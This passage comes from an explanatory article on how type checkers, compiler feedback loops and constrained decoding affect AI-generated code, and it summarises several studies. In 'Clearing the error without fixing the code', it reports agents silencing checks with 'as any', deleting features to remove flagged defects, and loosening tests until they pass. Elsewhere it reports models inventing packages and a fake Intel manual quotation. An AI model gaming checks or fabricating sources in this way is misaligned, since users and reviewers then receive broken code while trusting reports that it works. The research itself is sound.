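Miranda-Pena and colleagues also asked o3-mini to repair the failed programs, giving it the code and the error, with or without a type checker's report. More programs then ran. With Pyright's report, the share of GPT-4's DS-1000 answers that executed rose from 76.8% to 82.1%, but the share that gave the right result rose only from 47.7% to 48.7%. On DS-1000 and BigCodeBench, o3-mini generally did at least as well without either type checker's report.

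The researchers conclude that inventions mostly survived repair. Their results support this for BigCodeBench, where inventions made up 36.6% of the errors in GPT-4's answers before repair with Pyright and 34.5% afterwards. The total number of errors also hardly changed, so roughly nine in ten inventions remained. On ODEX the share often rose, though that could partly be because repair removed other errors faster. On DS-1000 it fell sharply, from 8.1% to 2.4% for GPT-4. Repair can therefore remove inventions, but a single attempt by one model often failed to do so.

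They also used the grammar to prevent inventions during generation, through constrained decoding, which blocks any next token that the grammar doesn't allow. They could do this only with the three open models. Inventions became less common in six of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, including all three on ODEX, and more common in the other three. Correct answers became less common in six of the nine. The average response took about 35 seconds instead of 22.

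Code that uses only real arguments can still fail to do what the user asked. In one example, the user asked for a horizontal stem plot, a chart that marks each value at the end of a line. Without the grammar, the model passed `use_line_collection`, an argument that the plotting function did not have. With the grammar, the model used only real arguments, but none of them made the plot horizontal.

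### What types do not describe

A program can also pass every type check and be wrong because it uses a real function for the wrong purpose. Suppose the shop wants to show a customer the five oldest orders, and a model writes:

```typescript
const oldest = orders.splice(0, 5);
```

The right method is `slice`, which copies the first five orders. `splice` removes them from the list and returns them. Both methods accept two numbers here and return an `Order[]`, so the type checker accepts either. With `splice`, the page still shows the correct five orders, but if the program then calculates the final bill from the same list, the bill leaves them out.

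A programmer could have prevented this by declaring the list as `readonly Order[]`, a type that has `slice` but not `splice`. The compiler would then reject the line just as it rejects `sumBy`. So a type checker can catch some misuse of real functions if someone has written the intended use into the types.

Most intentions are harder to express as types. The type of `amountDue` specifies that it takes a list of orders and a true-or-false value and returns a number. A function that returns the largest total, or adds up every total except the last, has the same type. Ordinary TypeScript types can't conveniently require the result to be the sum of all the totals, so checking that requires tests or proofs.

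Voronkova and colleagues estimate that about 78% of wrong programs have faulty logic. They studied short Python functions from two widely used benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, running each benchmark's tests on the models' answers and counting the failures in which the program ran but gave the wrong result. These made up between 62.9% and 90.6% of failures, depending on the model and the benchmark.

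This estimate probably overstates the share of logic errors in everyday programming. The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and the tasks were mostly self-contained puzzles that gave them few chances to misuse libraries. On BigCodeBench, which requires libraries, roughly 59% of Qwen3 8B's failures were programs that ran and gave a wrong result. Still, on both sets of tasks, most wrong programs had no errors that a type checker could find.

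In the same study, Pylint, a static analysis tool for Python, did poorly at separating correct programs from incorrect ones. The researchers measured how often it ranked a randomly chosen incorrect program as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Pylint scored between 52% and 64%, where guessing would score 50%. For each of the five models, it scored highest on BigCodeBench, where programs contain more library calls that could be wrong.

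Another experiment by Voronkova and colleagues shows that valid syntax is weak evidence that a program does what it is meant to do. When they hid half of each task description from CodeLlama 7B, an older open model, the share of correct programs fell from 25.9% to 15.0%, but the share with valid syntax fell only from 92.0% to 90.3%.

### False claims in comments

Compilers and type checkers ignore ordinary comments. If a model writes `// Excludes cancelled orders` above code that includes them, the program still compiles. A reader who trusts the comment may not check the code.

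Dasu and colleagues found many such claims when they tested models on impossible requests. Apart from the hallucinations, 31% of the responses were refusals, and 15% were legitimate answers that, for instance, corrected a misspelled package name. The hallucination rate ranged from 23% for MiniMax-M3 to 90% for CodeLlama 7B. The models wrongly refused only one of 1,547 requests that did have an answer, so caution doesn't explain the refusals.

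Some requests named packages or language features that do not exist. Others asked for something theoretically impossible, such as an exact count of the distinct items in an endless stream using fixed memory. The type of request largely determined whether a tool could catch the hallucination.

| Type of request | Would fail on install, import or call | Would run, but makes a false claim |
|---|---|---|
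| Impossible in theory | 4% | 80% |
| Names something that does not exist | 77% | 18% |
| Has a valid answer | 73% | 11% |
| All hallucinations | 47% | 43% |

The rest of the responses contained no code or code that would not parse.

A compiler can check that every function a program calls exists, but it can't check a quotation from a processor manual. Sixteen of the 17 models hallucinated on a request that relied on a processor being able to write 64 bytes of memory in a single step, visible to all its cores at once. One of them, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss 120B, made up a quotation from Intel's manual to confirm this and based a data structure on it.

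The 18% in the second row has a different cause. A model asked to use a fictional package sometimes wrote ordinary working code and put the fictional name in a comment or the explanation. The user might wrongly believe that the program uses the package.

The overall figure of 43% comes mostly from impossible requests, so it would be a mistake to apply it to ordinary work. On requests that had a valid answer, only 11% of the hallucinations were false claims in working code, although there were just 70 hallucinations in total. Nearly three quarters of those 70 would have failed on installation, import or a call. Even MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest hallucination rate on the impossible requests, invented two methods in Java's standard library on one of the tasks with a valid answer. A Java compiler would have rejected both.

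The wording of a request also affected the results. Models hallucinated on 64% of the impossible requests that asked for an example for internal documentation, but on 43% of those in which the user claimed to be learning the language. A language model did most of the grading, though it agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 138 responses. The researchers did not test the leading commercial models, which may do better.

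Larger models improved most on requests where a type checker is least useful. The hallucination rate on requests for something theoretically impossible fell from 84% for models of up to 7 billion parameters to 32% for those of 80 billion or more, but on requests that named something nonexistent it fell only from 88% to 61%. The largest models still made up code for 85% of the requests for nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages. Looking up the package names in a registry can catch these errors, as long as nobody has registered the names.

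## How does an error message lead to corrected code?

When a type checker rejects a line such as `orders.sumBy("total")` in a coding agent, the model that wrote the line usually rewrites it, using the checker's error message as a guide.

### The loop

The procedure has five steps:

1. The model writes a program in answer to the user's request.
2. The agent's software runs the compiler on the program.
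3. If the compiler accepts the program, the loop ends.
4. If not, the software adds the program and the compiler's diagnostic to the prompt. A diagnostic is the message that a checker gives when it rejects code, usually with a location and a reason.
5. The model edits the program or writes a new one, and the software goes back to step 2, unless the loop has used up its budget of rounds, time or money.

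Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Compilation*, treat the compiler as a function that takes a program p and returns a verdict and a diagnostic, C(p) = (ok, err). If M is the model and x is the request, then

p₀ = M(x), and pₖ₊₁ = M(x, pₖ, errₖ) for as long as ok is false.

Adding an error message to the prompt changes the probability of each next token without changing the model. Once the prompt contains `Property 'sumBy' does not exist on type 'Order[]'`, the model is much less likely to write `sumBy` again. If it tries `orders.map(order => order.total)` instead, the next message, `Type 'number[]' is not assignable to type 'number'`, makes it likely to try `reduce` third.

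Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues measured the effect of compiler feedback on seven recent models, using two difficult tasks in Rust, which has strict rules about memory. Without feedback, 65.9% of the programs failed to compile, on average. With up to 15 or 20 rounds of feedback, 20.7% failed. One of the tasks required a library function that had recently changed, so a model could easily write a call that no longer worked. On this task, 51.7% of Claude Opus 4.8's first attempts failed to compile, compared with 6.7% of its programs after feedback. The share of its programs that passed the tests rose from 43.3% to 85.0%. Across both tasks, the feedback process added almost four minutes per program.

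An error message can help only if the agent runs the check that produces it. *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* (2026) asked agents to extend LLVM, a large compiler project. Nearly all of their changes compiled. The few that didn't came from an agent that skipped the check and submitted code with undeclared names.

### Why later rounds repair less

If each round repairs a fraction q of the programs that still fail, then a fraction (1 − q)^k of the original failures remains after k rounds. With 20 failures and q = 0.7, 6 remain after one round, 1.8 after two and about 0.5 after three.

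This arithmetic is too optimistic because it assumes that every remaining program is as easy to repair as the first 20 were. Suppose that 15 of the 20 have a 90% chance of repair in each round and the other 5 have a 10% chance. The first round still repairs 14 on average, or 70%. But most of the 6 left have only a 10% chance of repair, so on average 4.2 remain after the second round and about 3.7 after the third.

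*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) found this pattern in practice. It gave seven models 164 short Python problems and up to four chances to repair each failure, with the error from the previous attempt to work from. The table adds up the results for all seven models.

| Repair round | Still failing before it | Repaired | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 229 | 78 | 34% |
| 2 | 151 | 21 | 14% |
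| 3 | 130 | 16 | 12% |
| 4 | 114 | 4 | 4% |

The repair rounds left 110 failures, compared with about 43 if every round had repaired 34% of the remaining failures. Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest to the example above. The first round repaired 15 of its 22 failures, but three more rounds repaired only one of the other seven.

The rounds also depend on each other because the same model makes every attempt and sees its previous answer. If it misunderstood the problem the first time, it may well misunderstand it again. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave a wrong result on the same problem five times in a row. A repair can also introduce a new mistake. On another problem, Llama 4 Maverick's first program gave a wrong result, the second used an undefined name, the next two gave wrong results again, and the last never finished.

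The kind of error also affects how often models fix it. Arimbur found that models eventually repaired about 77% of undefined names, but only about 45% of failures in which the program ran and gave the wrong result. The error message for an undefined name identifies the faulty word, while a wrong result shows only that there is a mistake somewhere. This helps with hallucinated code, since many invented functions produce an error that names them. However, Arimbur's tests used short puzzles, and in Python experiments by Miranda-Pena and colleagues, a single round of repair often left invented library features in place.

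In *Is Three the Magic Number?*, Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) ran loops of up to ten repairs with three low-cost models, on tasks that included writing code, writing tests and translating between languages. The first three or four rounds brought most of the gain, and improvements were close to zero soon after the fifth to seventh. How the gains changed from round to round depended more on the tool around the model, including the feedback it supplied, than on the model.

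Improving the feedback may help more than repeating it. In *SafeTrans* (2025), a system that translates C into Rust, many common errors remained after repeated compiler feedback. Its developers then added instructions and examples for each of these errors, which helped the best model resolve over 60% of them.

### What makes a diagnostic useful

A good type error message gives the location of the error, the expected type and the actual type. *Opera* (2026) includes an example from Proton Mail's web software, where a function had to accept any text as a label. The TypeScript compiler reported, at line 36, `Argument of type 'string' is not assignable to parameter of type 'MAILBOX_LABEL_IDS'`. The actual type is ordinary text and the expected type is a fixed set of labels, so the fix is to make that line accept ordinary text.

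The agent had all this information but didn't use it. The compiler had reported two errors, and after fixing the other one, the agent went on to search a different file. A second model monitoring the agent's work had to direct it back to line 36.

Some tools rearrange diagnostics before a model reads them. Compilers often print the faulty line with markers underneath for human readers. *Mitigating Implicit Inconsistencies in Patch Porting* (2026) describes a tool that takes the compiler's structured output and lists the faulty line, the faulty word, and the message with any explanatory notes. Clearer messages can measurably improve results. In *LLMs as Packagers of HPC Software* (2025), GPT-4.1 wrote installation recipes for scientific software, and more of them worked when the feedback included findings from an extra checking tool.

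### An experiment with four levels of detail

*Type-Error Ablation and AI Coding Agents* (Krishnamurthi and Flatt, 2026) is the most direct test of how much detail in an error message helps. The researchers used Shplait, a typed teaching language, because they could control how much its type checker reported or switch it off.

They began with ten correct programs of 54 to 113 lines, such as a shortest-path search and a small parser. From each they made six broken variants, 60 in all, by changing one place so that it caused a type error. The functions had no type annotations, so the checker had to infer every type from how the code used each value. An agent then tried to repair each variant at four levels of feedback:

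- With the type checker off, it saw only which tests failed.
- At the minimal level, it saw the two types that conflicted, such as `Int vs. Listof(Int)`, a number and a list of numbers.
- At the next level, it also saw the place where the checker had detected the conflict.
- At the most detailed level, it saw all the expressions, with their locations, that the checker was still comparing when it found the conflict.

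At the three levels with type checking, the agent also saw test failures once its program had passed the type checker. Krishnamurthi and Flatt ran each of the 60 variants ten times at each of the four levels, for a total of 2,400 trials with Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, a small open model that can run on a laptop. They then ran two more rounds of the same size with a stronger model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In the second of these, they replaced every meaningful name in the programs with random letters.

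| Feedback | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5, meaningless names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test failures only | 33.5% | 92.8% | 62.8% |
| Conflicting types | 41.7% | 93.3% | 54.0% |
| Types and one location | 47.8% | 94.2% | 65.8% |
| Types and all locations | 52.8% | 95.7% | 69.7% |

More detail helped the small model at every step. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the differences were small when the names were intact, probably because it could repair nearly all of these programs anyway. When the names were meaningless, it did worse with the bare types than with test failures alone, but it did best with the full detail.

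Successful repairs seldom took more than one round of the loop. For the small model, the median was one round at every level, which suggests that a detailed message helps mainly by improving the first attempt.

The averages hide large differences between programs. One variant of a search tree mistakenly used `cons`, which adds an item to a list, instead of `append`, which joins two lists. The small model repaired it in all ten runs when it saw one location, but in only two when it saw all the locations. For a variant of a queue, the model made no repairs when it saw one location and ten when it saw them all.

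Krishnamurthi and Flatt meant the minimal level to give no locations, but while rechecking their data they discovered that a bug sometimes made it give one. The increase from 41.7% to 47.8% therefore doesn't isolate the value of a location. The increase from 33.5% to 41.7% doesn't isolate the value of type checking either, because switching the checker off also replaced a short message with a long list of failed tests.

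### When the error is somewhere else

A checker reports where it found a conflict, which may not be where the mistake is. In 21 of the 60 Shplait variants, the reported line was not the one Krishnamurthi and Flatt had changed, and in the worst case it was 44 lines away. They saw no obvious link between this distance and the repair rate, but did not test for one.

The same thing can happen in the shop's program, even with declared types. Suppose a model declares an order's total as text when it is a number. The compiler accepts the declaration but reports an error in `amountDue`, at the line that returns the latest total, because that function is declared to return a number. A model that looks only at that line may convert the total to a number there and leave the declaration wrong.

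The wrong declaration would also cause errors wherever else the code uses a total as a number, such as in tax and refunds. In the Rust experiments, an average report on a finished file contained 13.8 diagnostics, and some contained several hundred. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues attribute much of this to single mistakes that cause a series of others, which is one reason to check code while the model is still writing it. Every line of Shplait's detailed messages concerned the same conflict, but with a long report like this, the model has to work out which error caused the others.

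### How often does code that compiles also work?

Programmers who like typed languages often say that if a program passes the type checker, it probably works. Krishnamurthi and Flatt found support for this. The small model produced 872 programs that passed the type checker, and 854 of them (97.9%) also passed every test.

They warn that the design of the experiment may explain much of this. Each program had a single planted error, so undoing that error was enough to correct it. The programs were also textbook algorithms, which a model has probably seen many times in training. Claude Haiku 4.5 often recognised the algorithm even when the names were meaningless.

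The 97.9% figure may also leave out some failures. The 18 exceptions match the number of trials that ran out of time with a well-typed program that failed its tests. Another 37% to 51% of trials at the three typed levels ended because the agent ran out of retries, and the published table does not show how many of their final programs passed the type checker. If any did, the true share is lower.

Larger programs that compile are less likely to pass their tests. After the loop, 93.3% of Claude Opus 4.8's programs for the changed library functions compiled and 85.0% passed their tests, so about nine in ten of those that compiled also passed. When the task was to translate whole C libraries into Rust, about two in three of the programs that compiled also passed.

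Errors in real projects are harder still to fix. *ComBench* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) collected 200 compilation errors from the histories of four large C and C++ projects. GPT-5, now an older model, had one attempt at each, with the relevant files and the full diagnostics in its prompt. It produced 146 repairs that compiled, but experts judged only 82 of these (56%) faithful to what the developers intended. Claude Sonnet 4 made 68 faithful repairs with one attempt at each error, and 84 when it worked as an agent that could search the project and recompile. Expert review is stricter than a set of tests, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 97.9%, but the gap is very large.

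One of GPT-5's failures involved an undeclared name, the same error that an invented function would cause. The name was `PROV_R_FAILED_DURING_DERIVATION`, an error code in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A nearby comment gave a weak key as the likely cause of the error that the code reports. GPT-5 replaced the name with `ERR_R_INTERNAL_ERROR`, a general code that did exist. The program then compiled, but it would send a misleading alert to the other side of the connection.

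### Clearing the error without fixing the code

The loop ends when the compiler accepts the program, and a correct repair is only one way to get there. A model could delete the branch for closed accounts from `amountDue`, or make it return 0. It could also keep the invented method and switch off the check:

```typescript
return (orders as any).sumBy("total");
```

`as any` is a cast, an instruction to treat a value as having a different type. The compiler then accepts the line, and the mistake stays hidden until the line runs, as in the Python version.

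Agents write `any` more often than people do. *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026) compared 545 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) by coding agents with 269 by people, all involving TypeScript types. Agents added `any` an average of 2.16 times per pull request, compared with 0.24 times for people. Agents also used more casts and more non-null assertions, which tell the compiler to assume that a value is not missing.

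The difference doesn't prove that agents add `any` nine times as readily in the same situation, since the two groups may have worked on different tasks. Agents also used more of almost every type feature, including the safe ones. The counts varied widely, with the averages only about a third of a standard deviation apart, so a minority of pull requests may account for much of the gap. GitHub Copilot's agent removed more uses of `any` than it added. The counts also don't show why an agent wrote `any`, which programmers sometimes use for good reasons.

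Deletion is easier to identify. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted defects in 25 pull requests that each added a small feature to an open-source project. Most of the defects broke a project's own rules, such as which parts of the code may use which others. Each of three models worked on every pull request five times in each condition, for a total of 125 runs per model per condition. The table shows the number of runs in which the defect disappeared because the agent removed or emptied a newly added file, or undid the change.

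| Model | No checker | Checker reports defects | Checker reports defects and deleted files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 19 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44 | 17 | 0 |

Without the checker, the strongest model, Claude Fable 5.1, deleted the most. It removed the defect in 100 of its 125 runs, but in 44 of those it also removed the feature. Reporting where the defects were did not stop the deletions, which became rare only when the checker also reported missing files.

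These rates may not apply to compiler errors. The agents had no compiler and could not run tests, so they had fewer ways to confirm a proper repair. Wynter's company also sells the checker. Still, every one of these deletions would have counted as a success if the score had measured only whether the defect was gone.

Agents can weaken tests in a similar way. In *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026), agents wrote tests that used stand-ins for other parts of a program, and kept correcting errors until every test ran successfully. They may have achieved some of that success by dropping or loosening conditions the tests were supposed to check, such as how many times the program called a function.

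Sometimes it is reasonable to silence a checker, as long as the developers know about it. *AgenticTyper* (2026) adds types to old JavaScript projects without changing how they run. If an agent can't resolve a type error without changing the program's behaviour, it is told to insert `@ts-expect-error`, a comment that makes the compiler ignore an error on the next line. The agent marks real bugs for a person to review. After each edit, the system compares the compiler's JavaScript output with the original. The compiler removes types from this output, so any difference means that the agent has changed what the program does.

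## Can code be checked while the model is still writing it?

In the repair loop, the compiler runs only after the model has finished a program. A model that calls a nonexistent method on line 5 may write another hundred lines that depend on it before the compiler reports the error. Researchers have tried two ways of checking earlier. At each step, constrained decoding blocks every token that would make it impossible to complete a valid program. Generative compilation, introduced in July 2026, runs an ordinary compiler on the unfinished program and interrupts the model when there is an error.

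### Blocking tokens

Constrained decoding relies on a prefix checker, which determines whether the text so far could be the beginning of a valid program. If `orders` is a list, the checker accepts `return orders.` because the model could still write `length`, but it rejects `return orders.sum` because no list method starts with `sum`.

The software that runs the model then changes the probabilities. If the model gives token t the probability p(t | c), constrained decoding uses

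q(t | c) = p(t | c) / α(c) if the checker accepts c followed by t, and 0 otherwise,

where α(c) is the total probability of all the accepted tokens. Suppose that after `return orders.` the model gives `sum` a probability of 60%, `reduce` 30% and `map` 10%. The checker blocks `sum`, so α is 0.4. The probability of `reduce` rises to 0.3 / 0.4 = 75%, and that of `map` to 25%.

Early systems checked unfinished output against a grammar, because an ordinary compiler rejects almost every unfinished program, including those that are correct so far. In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023), an incremental parser, which can process incomplete text, lists the allowed tokens at every step. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) speeds this up by working out in advance how the model's tokens fit the grammar's symbols.

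A grammar covers only syntax, so it accepts `orders.sumBy("total")` even if `sumBy` doesn't exist. To reject such calls, someone has to add the names in each library to the grammar. Miranda-Pena and colleagues did this for Python, with mixed results.

### The 94% figure

In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) had six open models with 2 to 34 billion parameters write short TypeScript functions for the HumanEval and MBPP benchmarks. On average, 6% of the compilation errors were syntax errors and the other 94% were failed type checks, which is a good reason to constrain types as well as syntax.

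The 94% is a share of compilation errors, not of all mistakes. When the models wrote HumanEval functions from a description, about 8% of the programs failed to compile, but about 43% failed their tests. So roughly four in five of the programs that failed their tests had compiled.

The figure also doesn't measure hallucination, because type errors include ordinary bugs, such as a function that doesn't return a value in every case, as well as invented methods. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and current models working on large projects may make a different mix of errors.

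### Looking for a route to the right type

To enforce types, a prefix checker has to consider what the model could still add to an expression. Suppose a program declares `s` as a string, and the model has written:

```typescript
let n: number = s.
```

The completed expression has to be a number, but the next member doesn't have to be one.

| Text after `s.` | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `length` | Allowed | It is a number |
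| `size` | Blocked | Strings have no member whose name starts with "si" |
| `toUpperCase` | Allowed | Calling it gives a string, and `.length` can follow |
| `toUpperCase();` | Blocked at the semicolon | The expression would end as a string |

The checker of Mündler and colleagues reaches the third verdict with a search. It treats types as points in a network, and operations as links from one type to another:

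1. It looks up the type of `s.toUpperCase`, which is a function that takes no arguments and returns a string.
2. Calling that function leads to the type string.
3. From string, `.length` leads to number, which is the required type, so the checker allows `toUpperCase`.

If the search runs out of links before it reaches the required type, the checker blocks the token. The search marks each type it has visited so that it doesn't loop, but it could still run forever. In TypeScript, every function has a member called `valueOf`, which is itself a function that returns the original function. That member has its own `valueOf`, and so on without end. The checker therefore skips types that are more complicated than both the current type and the required one, unless they contain a basic type that it hasn't yet explored. As a result, it blocks some valid but unusual expressions.

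The search handles single expressions. For the whole program, Mündler and colleagues built a prefix automaton. An automaton reads text one character at a time, moves between states according to fixed rules, and accepts the text if it finishes in one of certain final states. In a prefix automaton, every state can lead to a final state, so if at least one state remains after the latest character, the code written so far can be completed into a valid program.

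The automaton can be in several states at once. If a program has declared a number called `x` and a string called `xy`, both remain possible after the model writes `x`. Each state also records the declared variables and the type that the current expression must have. Mündler and colleagues built the automaton from smaller ones for names, values, expressions and statements, and used the type search to remove steps that can't lead to an expression of the required type.

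In one MBPP task, CodeLlama 34B wrote `parseInt(num`, but `num` was a number and `parseInt` requires text. Without constraints, the model continued with `, 10)`, which doesn't compile. When constraints blocked the first characters of that continuation, the model wrote `.toString()`, which turns the number into text.

When the researchers tried checking every token in the vocabulary at each step, every task ran past the five-minute limit. Their system instead checks only the token the model picks, and has the model pick again if the checker rejects it. In a test with Gemma 2 2B, the first pick passed 99.4% of the time. Constrained generation took about 39% longer than usual on HumanEval and 52% longer on MBPP.

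### Results by task

The next table shows the results of Mündler and colleagues, averaged over the six models. In the repair task, the models received a program that had failed to compile, along with the compiler's error message.

| Task | Benchmark | Reduction in programs that fail to compile | Pass tests, no constraints | Pass tests, with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a function from a description | HumanEval | 75% | 57.5% | 59.3% |
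| | MBPP | 52% | 60.1% | 61.9% |
| Translate a function from Python | HumanEval | At least 55% for each model | 75.0% | 77.9% |
| | MBPP | 45% | 73.0% | 76.5% |
| Repair a program | HumanEval | 57% | 34.1% | 41.0% |
| | MBPP | 50% | 29.0% | 37.2% |

Constraints prevented about half or more of the compilation failures in most rows, but the share of programs that passed their tests rose by only about 2 to 8 percentage points. Outside the repair task, few programs had failed to compile without constraints, and some of those that compiled only with constraints still failed their tests. For Gemma 2 27B, 17 of 26 such programs passed.

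The experiment's design also favoured the constraints. The checker covers only part of TypeScript, so the researchers used it only on programs that had already failed to compile and left the others unchanged. The constraints therefore couldn't break a working program. Every failed program also got a second try, which might sometimes have succeeded without the constraints.

The checker lacks parts of TypeScript that real projects use. It doesn't support types that the program defines, so it couldn't handle the shop's `amountDue`, which takes a list of `Order` values. It also doesn't support imports, apart from one cryptography library, so it can't block an invented function in a library.

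### When constraints make code worse

In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) removed the safeguard and applied the same checker to every program. They generated more than 100,000 programs with the same six models. The unconstrained programs passed their tests significantly more often in all but two settings. The largest gap was for Qwen2.5 32B on HumanEval, where 82.3% of its programs passed without constraints and 72.3% passed with them.

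One of their examples shows how this happens. A model had to count palindromes and started to call `isPalindrome`, a function it would have defined later in the file. TypeScript allows this, but the checker doesn't support it. Once the model had written `is`, the checker allowed only names that already existed, so the model wrote `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether a value is not a number. The model then defined a helper called `isN`, which the program never used. The program compiled but gave wrong answers.

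The checker had turned a correct program into one with a mistake that no compiler can detect. In other runs, the same substitution made the model repeat itself until it reached the time or length limit. This problem could affect many programs. Without constraints, Gemma 2 2B wrote 4,231 HumanEval solutions that compiled, and the checker would have rejected 982 of them (23%).

A checker that accepts the whole language can help, at least with small models. Biagiola and colleagues tested this on TOML, a simple format for configuration files. With a full TOML grammar, the share of files that exactly matched the reference rose from 31.3% to 48.1% for Gemma 2 2B, but only from 40.3% to 41.3% for Qwen2.5 32B. It stayed at 62.5% for the newer Qwen3-Coder-Next, which rarely makes syntax errors. TOML permits a space before an equals sign, and people usually write one. When the researchers changed one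 grammar rule to forbid that space, Qwen3-Coder-Next's share of exact matches fell from 62.5% to 1.9%.

### Distortion with a perfect checker

Even a checker that makes no mistakes changes which valid programs a model tends to write. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A model writes five digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The grammar accepts `00000` and every string that starts with 1, which makes 17 valid strings. The model gives them all the same probability, so each should have a probability of 1/17. But under constrained decoding, the first digit is 0 half the time, and the checker then blocks every 1 that follows, so `00000` comes out with a probability of 1/2.

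In general, constrained decoding gives a valid text y the probability

q(y) = p(y) / (α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ),

where each α is the total probability of the allowed tokens at that step. For `00000` this is (1/32) / (1 × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½) = 1/2. The more often the checker has to block likely tokens, the more it inflates the text that results. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) calls this a "projection tax" that accumulates over many steps.

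*AdapTrack* (2025) defines the goal as preserving the relative probabilities of valid programs, so that a program twice as likely as another without the constraint is still twice as likely with it. Blocking tokens one at a time can't guarantee this, because the checker tests only whether a valid continuation exists, not how probable it is.

Several methods reduce the distortion. *TreeCoder* (2025) describes three that draw many samples and adjust or replace them until they follow the right probabilities, which takes extra time or memory. Özgü and colleagues train a small add-on that uses the state of the parser to estimate how likely the model is to finish with valid text. By a standard measure, this brought the output four to five times closer to the right probabilities than plain blocking did, and took at most 25% longer. The repeated sampling method they compared it with took up to 20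 times as long as plain blocking.

Developers can also train the model to write well under the constraint, as *GrammarRL* (2026) does with grammars. When Biagiola and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 32B to write code that the TypeScript checker accepts, its HumanEval score with constraints rose from 72.3% to 77.6%. The trained model scored 82.0% without constraints.

### Completing the program for the compiler

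Type rules also take a lot of work to rebuild. The part of the Rust compiler that checks programs has about 600,000 lines of code, and a prefix checker for Rust would have to reproduce much of what it does. Niels Mündler-Sasahara, who had led the TypeScript work as Niels Mündler, and his colleagues avoided this in generative compilation by keeping the compiler and changing the program it receives.

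Their tool, which they call a sealor, turns an unfinished program into a complete one. If S is the sealor and C the compiler, the check on an unfinished program c is C(S(c)).

The main example in their paper depends on Rust's rule about borrowing. A program can borrow a value, which means referring to it without making a copy. While a borrow is still in use, nothing else may change the value. A model is writing a function that cuts the header off a message and formats the rest for a log. In simplified form, it has got this far:

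```rust
let tag = &msg[..8];
msg.drain(..8);
let prio = tag.
```

The first line makes `tag` a borrowed view of the message's first eight characters. The second line deletes those characters. This is fine as long as the program never uses `tag` again, but the third line does. The error becomes unavoidable at the final dot, because until then `tag` could have been the start of a longer name, such as a function the model would define later.

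The sealor keeps the two finished lines and replaces the unfinished one with something that uses `tag` but leaves open what comes after the dot. It then adds a placeholder for the function's result and closes the function:

```rust
let tag = &msg[..8];
msg.drain(..8);
&tag;
hole_val()
```

The compiler rejects this program because of the borrow. The software rewrites the error message to refer to the model's own text, so the model never receives the sealed version, and asks the model to start again. This time the model makes `tag` a separate copy of the header. If the check had run only at the end of the function, the error message would have come four and a half lines later.

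Constrained decoding would have worked badly here because it would have blocked the dot without an explanation, and the model couldn't have gone back to change the first line. The model could only have continued with an unlikely longer name that starts with "tag".

The sealor uses two placeholders. The first, `hole_val()`, stands for a value of whatever type the surrounding code requires, which in the example is text. The second, `hole_div()`, marks a point the program never gets past, which is useful in half-written branches and loops. Suppose the body of a loop gives away a value, and the model is about to write the line that replaces it. If the sealor just closed the loop, the compiler would report that the value is missing on the second pass. Putting `hole_div()` at the end of the body prevents this false alarm because the loop never reaches a second pass.

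### Which mistakes a prefix check can afford

A prefix check is complete if it never rejects text that could still become a valid program, and sound if it never accepts text that can't. For languages with rich type rules, no algorithm can be both.

Constrained decoding requires a sound checker, one that never accepts a dead end, because the model can't remove a token it has already written and so could no longer produce a valid program. Completeness matters more in generative compilation, because a false alarm makes the model discard good code. Missing a dead end is less serious there, since a later check can catch it and the model can then start again.

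Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues give a computer-checked proof that their sealor for a small Rust-like language is complete, and that it is sound whenever the model has just finished a statement. For Rust itself, they give informal arguments.

Completeness can delay the detection of hallucinations. If a model calls an unknown function, it might define that function later in the file, so the software has to wait before reporting an error. The researchers replayed 961 faulty files and measured how many lines past the error the model would have written before the first report. The median delay was 3 lines, compared with 89 when the compiler ran at the end of the file. In the slowest quarter of cases, though, the delay was at least 25 lines, and 90.5% of those errors involved a name, import, method or function that the compiler couldn't find. Many invented functions would produce errors of this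 kind.

### Results for seven models

Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested seven models on the same Rust tasks with both ordinary compiler feedback and generative compilation. The models translated 20 C libraries and wrote 30 small programs that required recently changed library functions. The limit on rounds of feedback was the same in both conditions, but with generative compilation, up to 10 rounds could come from interrupting the model in the middle of a file. In each cell below, the first figure is for compiling only finished files and the second is for generative compilation.

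| Model | Translation: fail to compile | Translation: pass tests | Changed functions: fail to compile | Changed functions: pass tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.5% → 2.6% | 61.0% → 62.3% | 6.7% → 0.0% | 85.0% → 86.7% |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 3.9% → 1.8% | 61.0% → 61.8% | 13.3% → 3.3% | 75.0% → 80.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14.0% → 10.5% | 50.4% → 52.2% | 16.7% → 13.3% | 78.3% → 80.0% |
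| Kimi K2.7 Code | 38.6% → 11.0% | 39.9% → 53.9% | 13.3% → 3.3% | 76.7% → 83.3% |
| GLM 5.2 | 17.1% → 15.4% | 51.3% → 50.4% | 45.0% → 16.7% | 53.3% → 71.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 13.2% → 12.7% | 54.8% → 53.1% | 21.7% → 15.0% | 68.3% → 71.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 36.0% → 35.1% | 30.3% → 33.3% | 43.3% → 43.3% | 48.3% → 41.7% |

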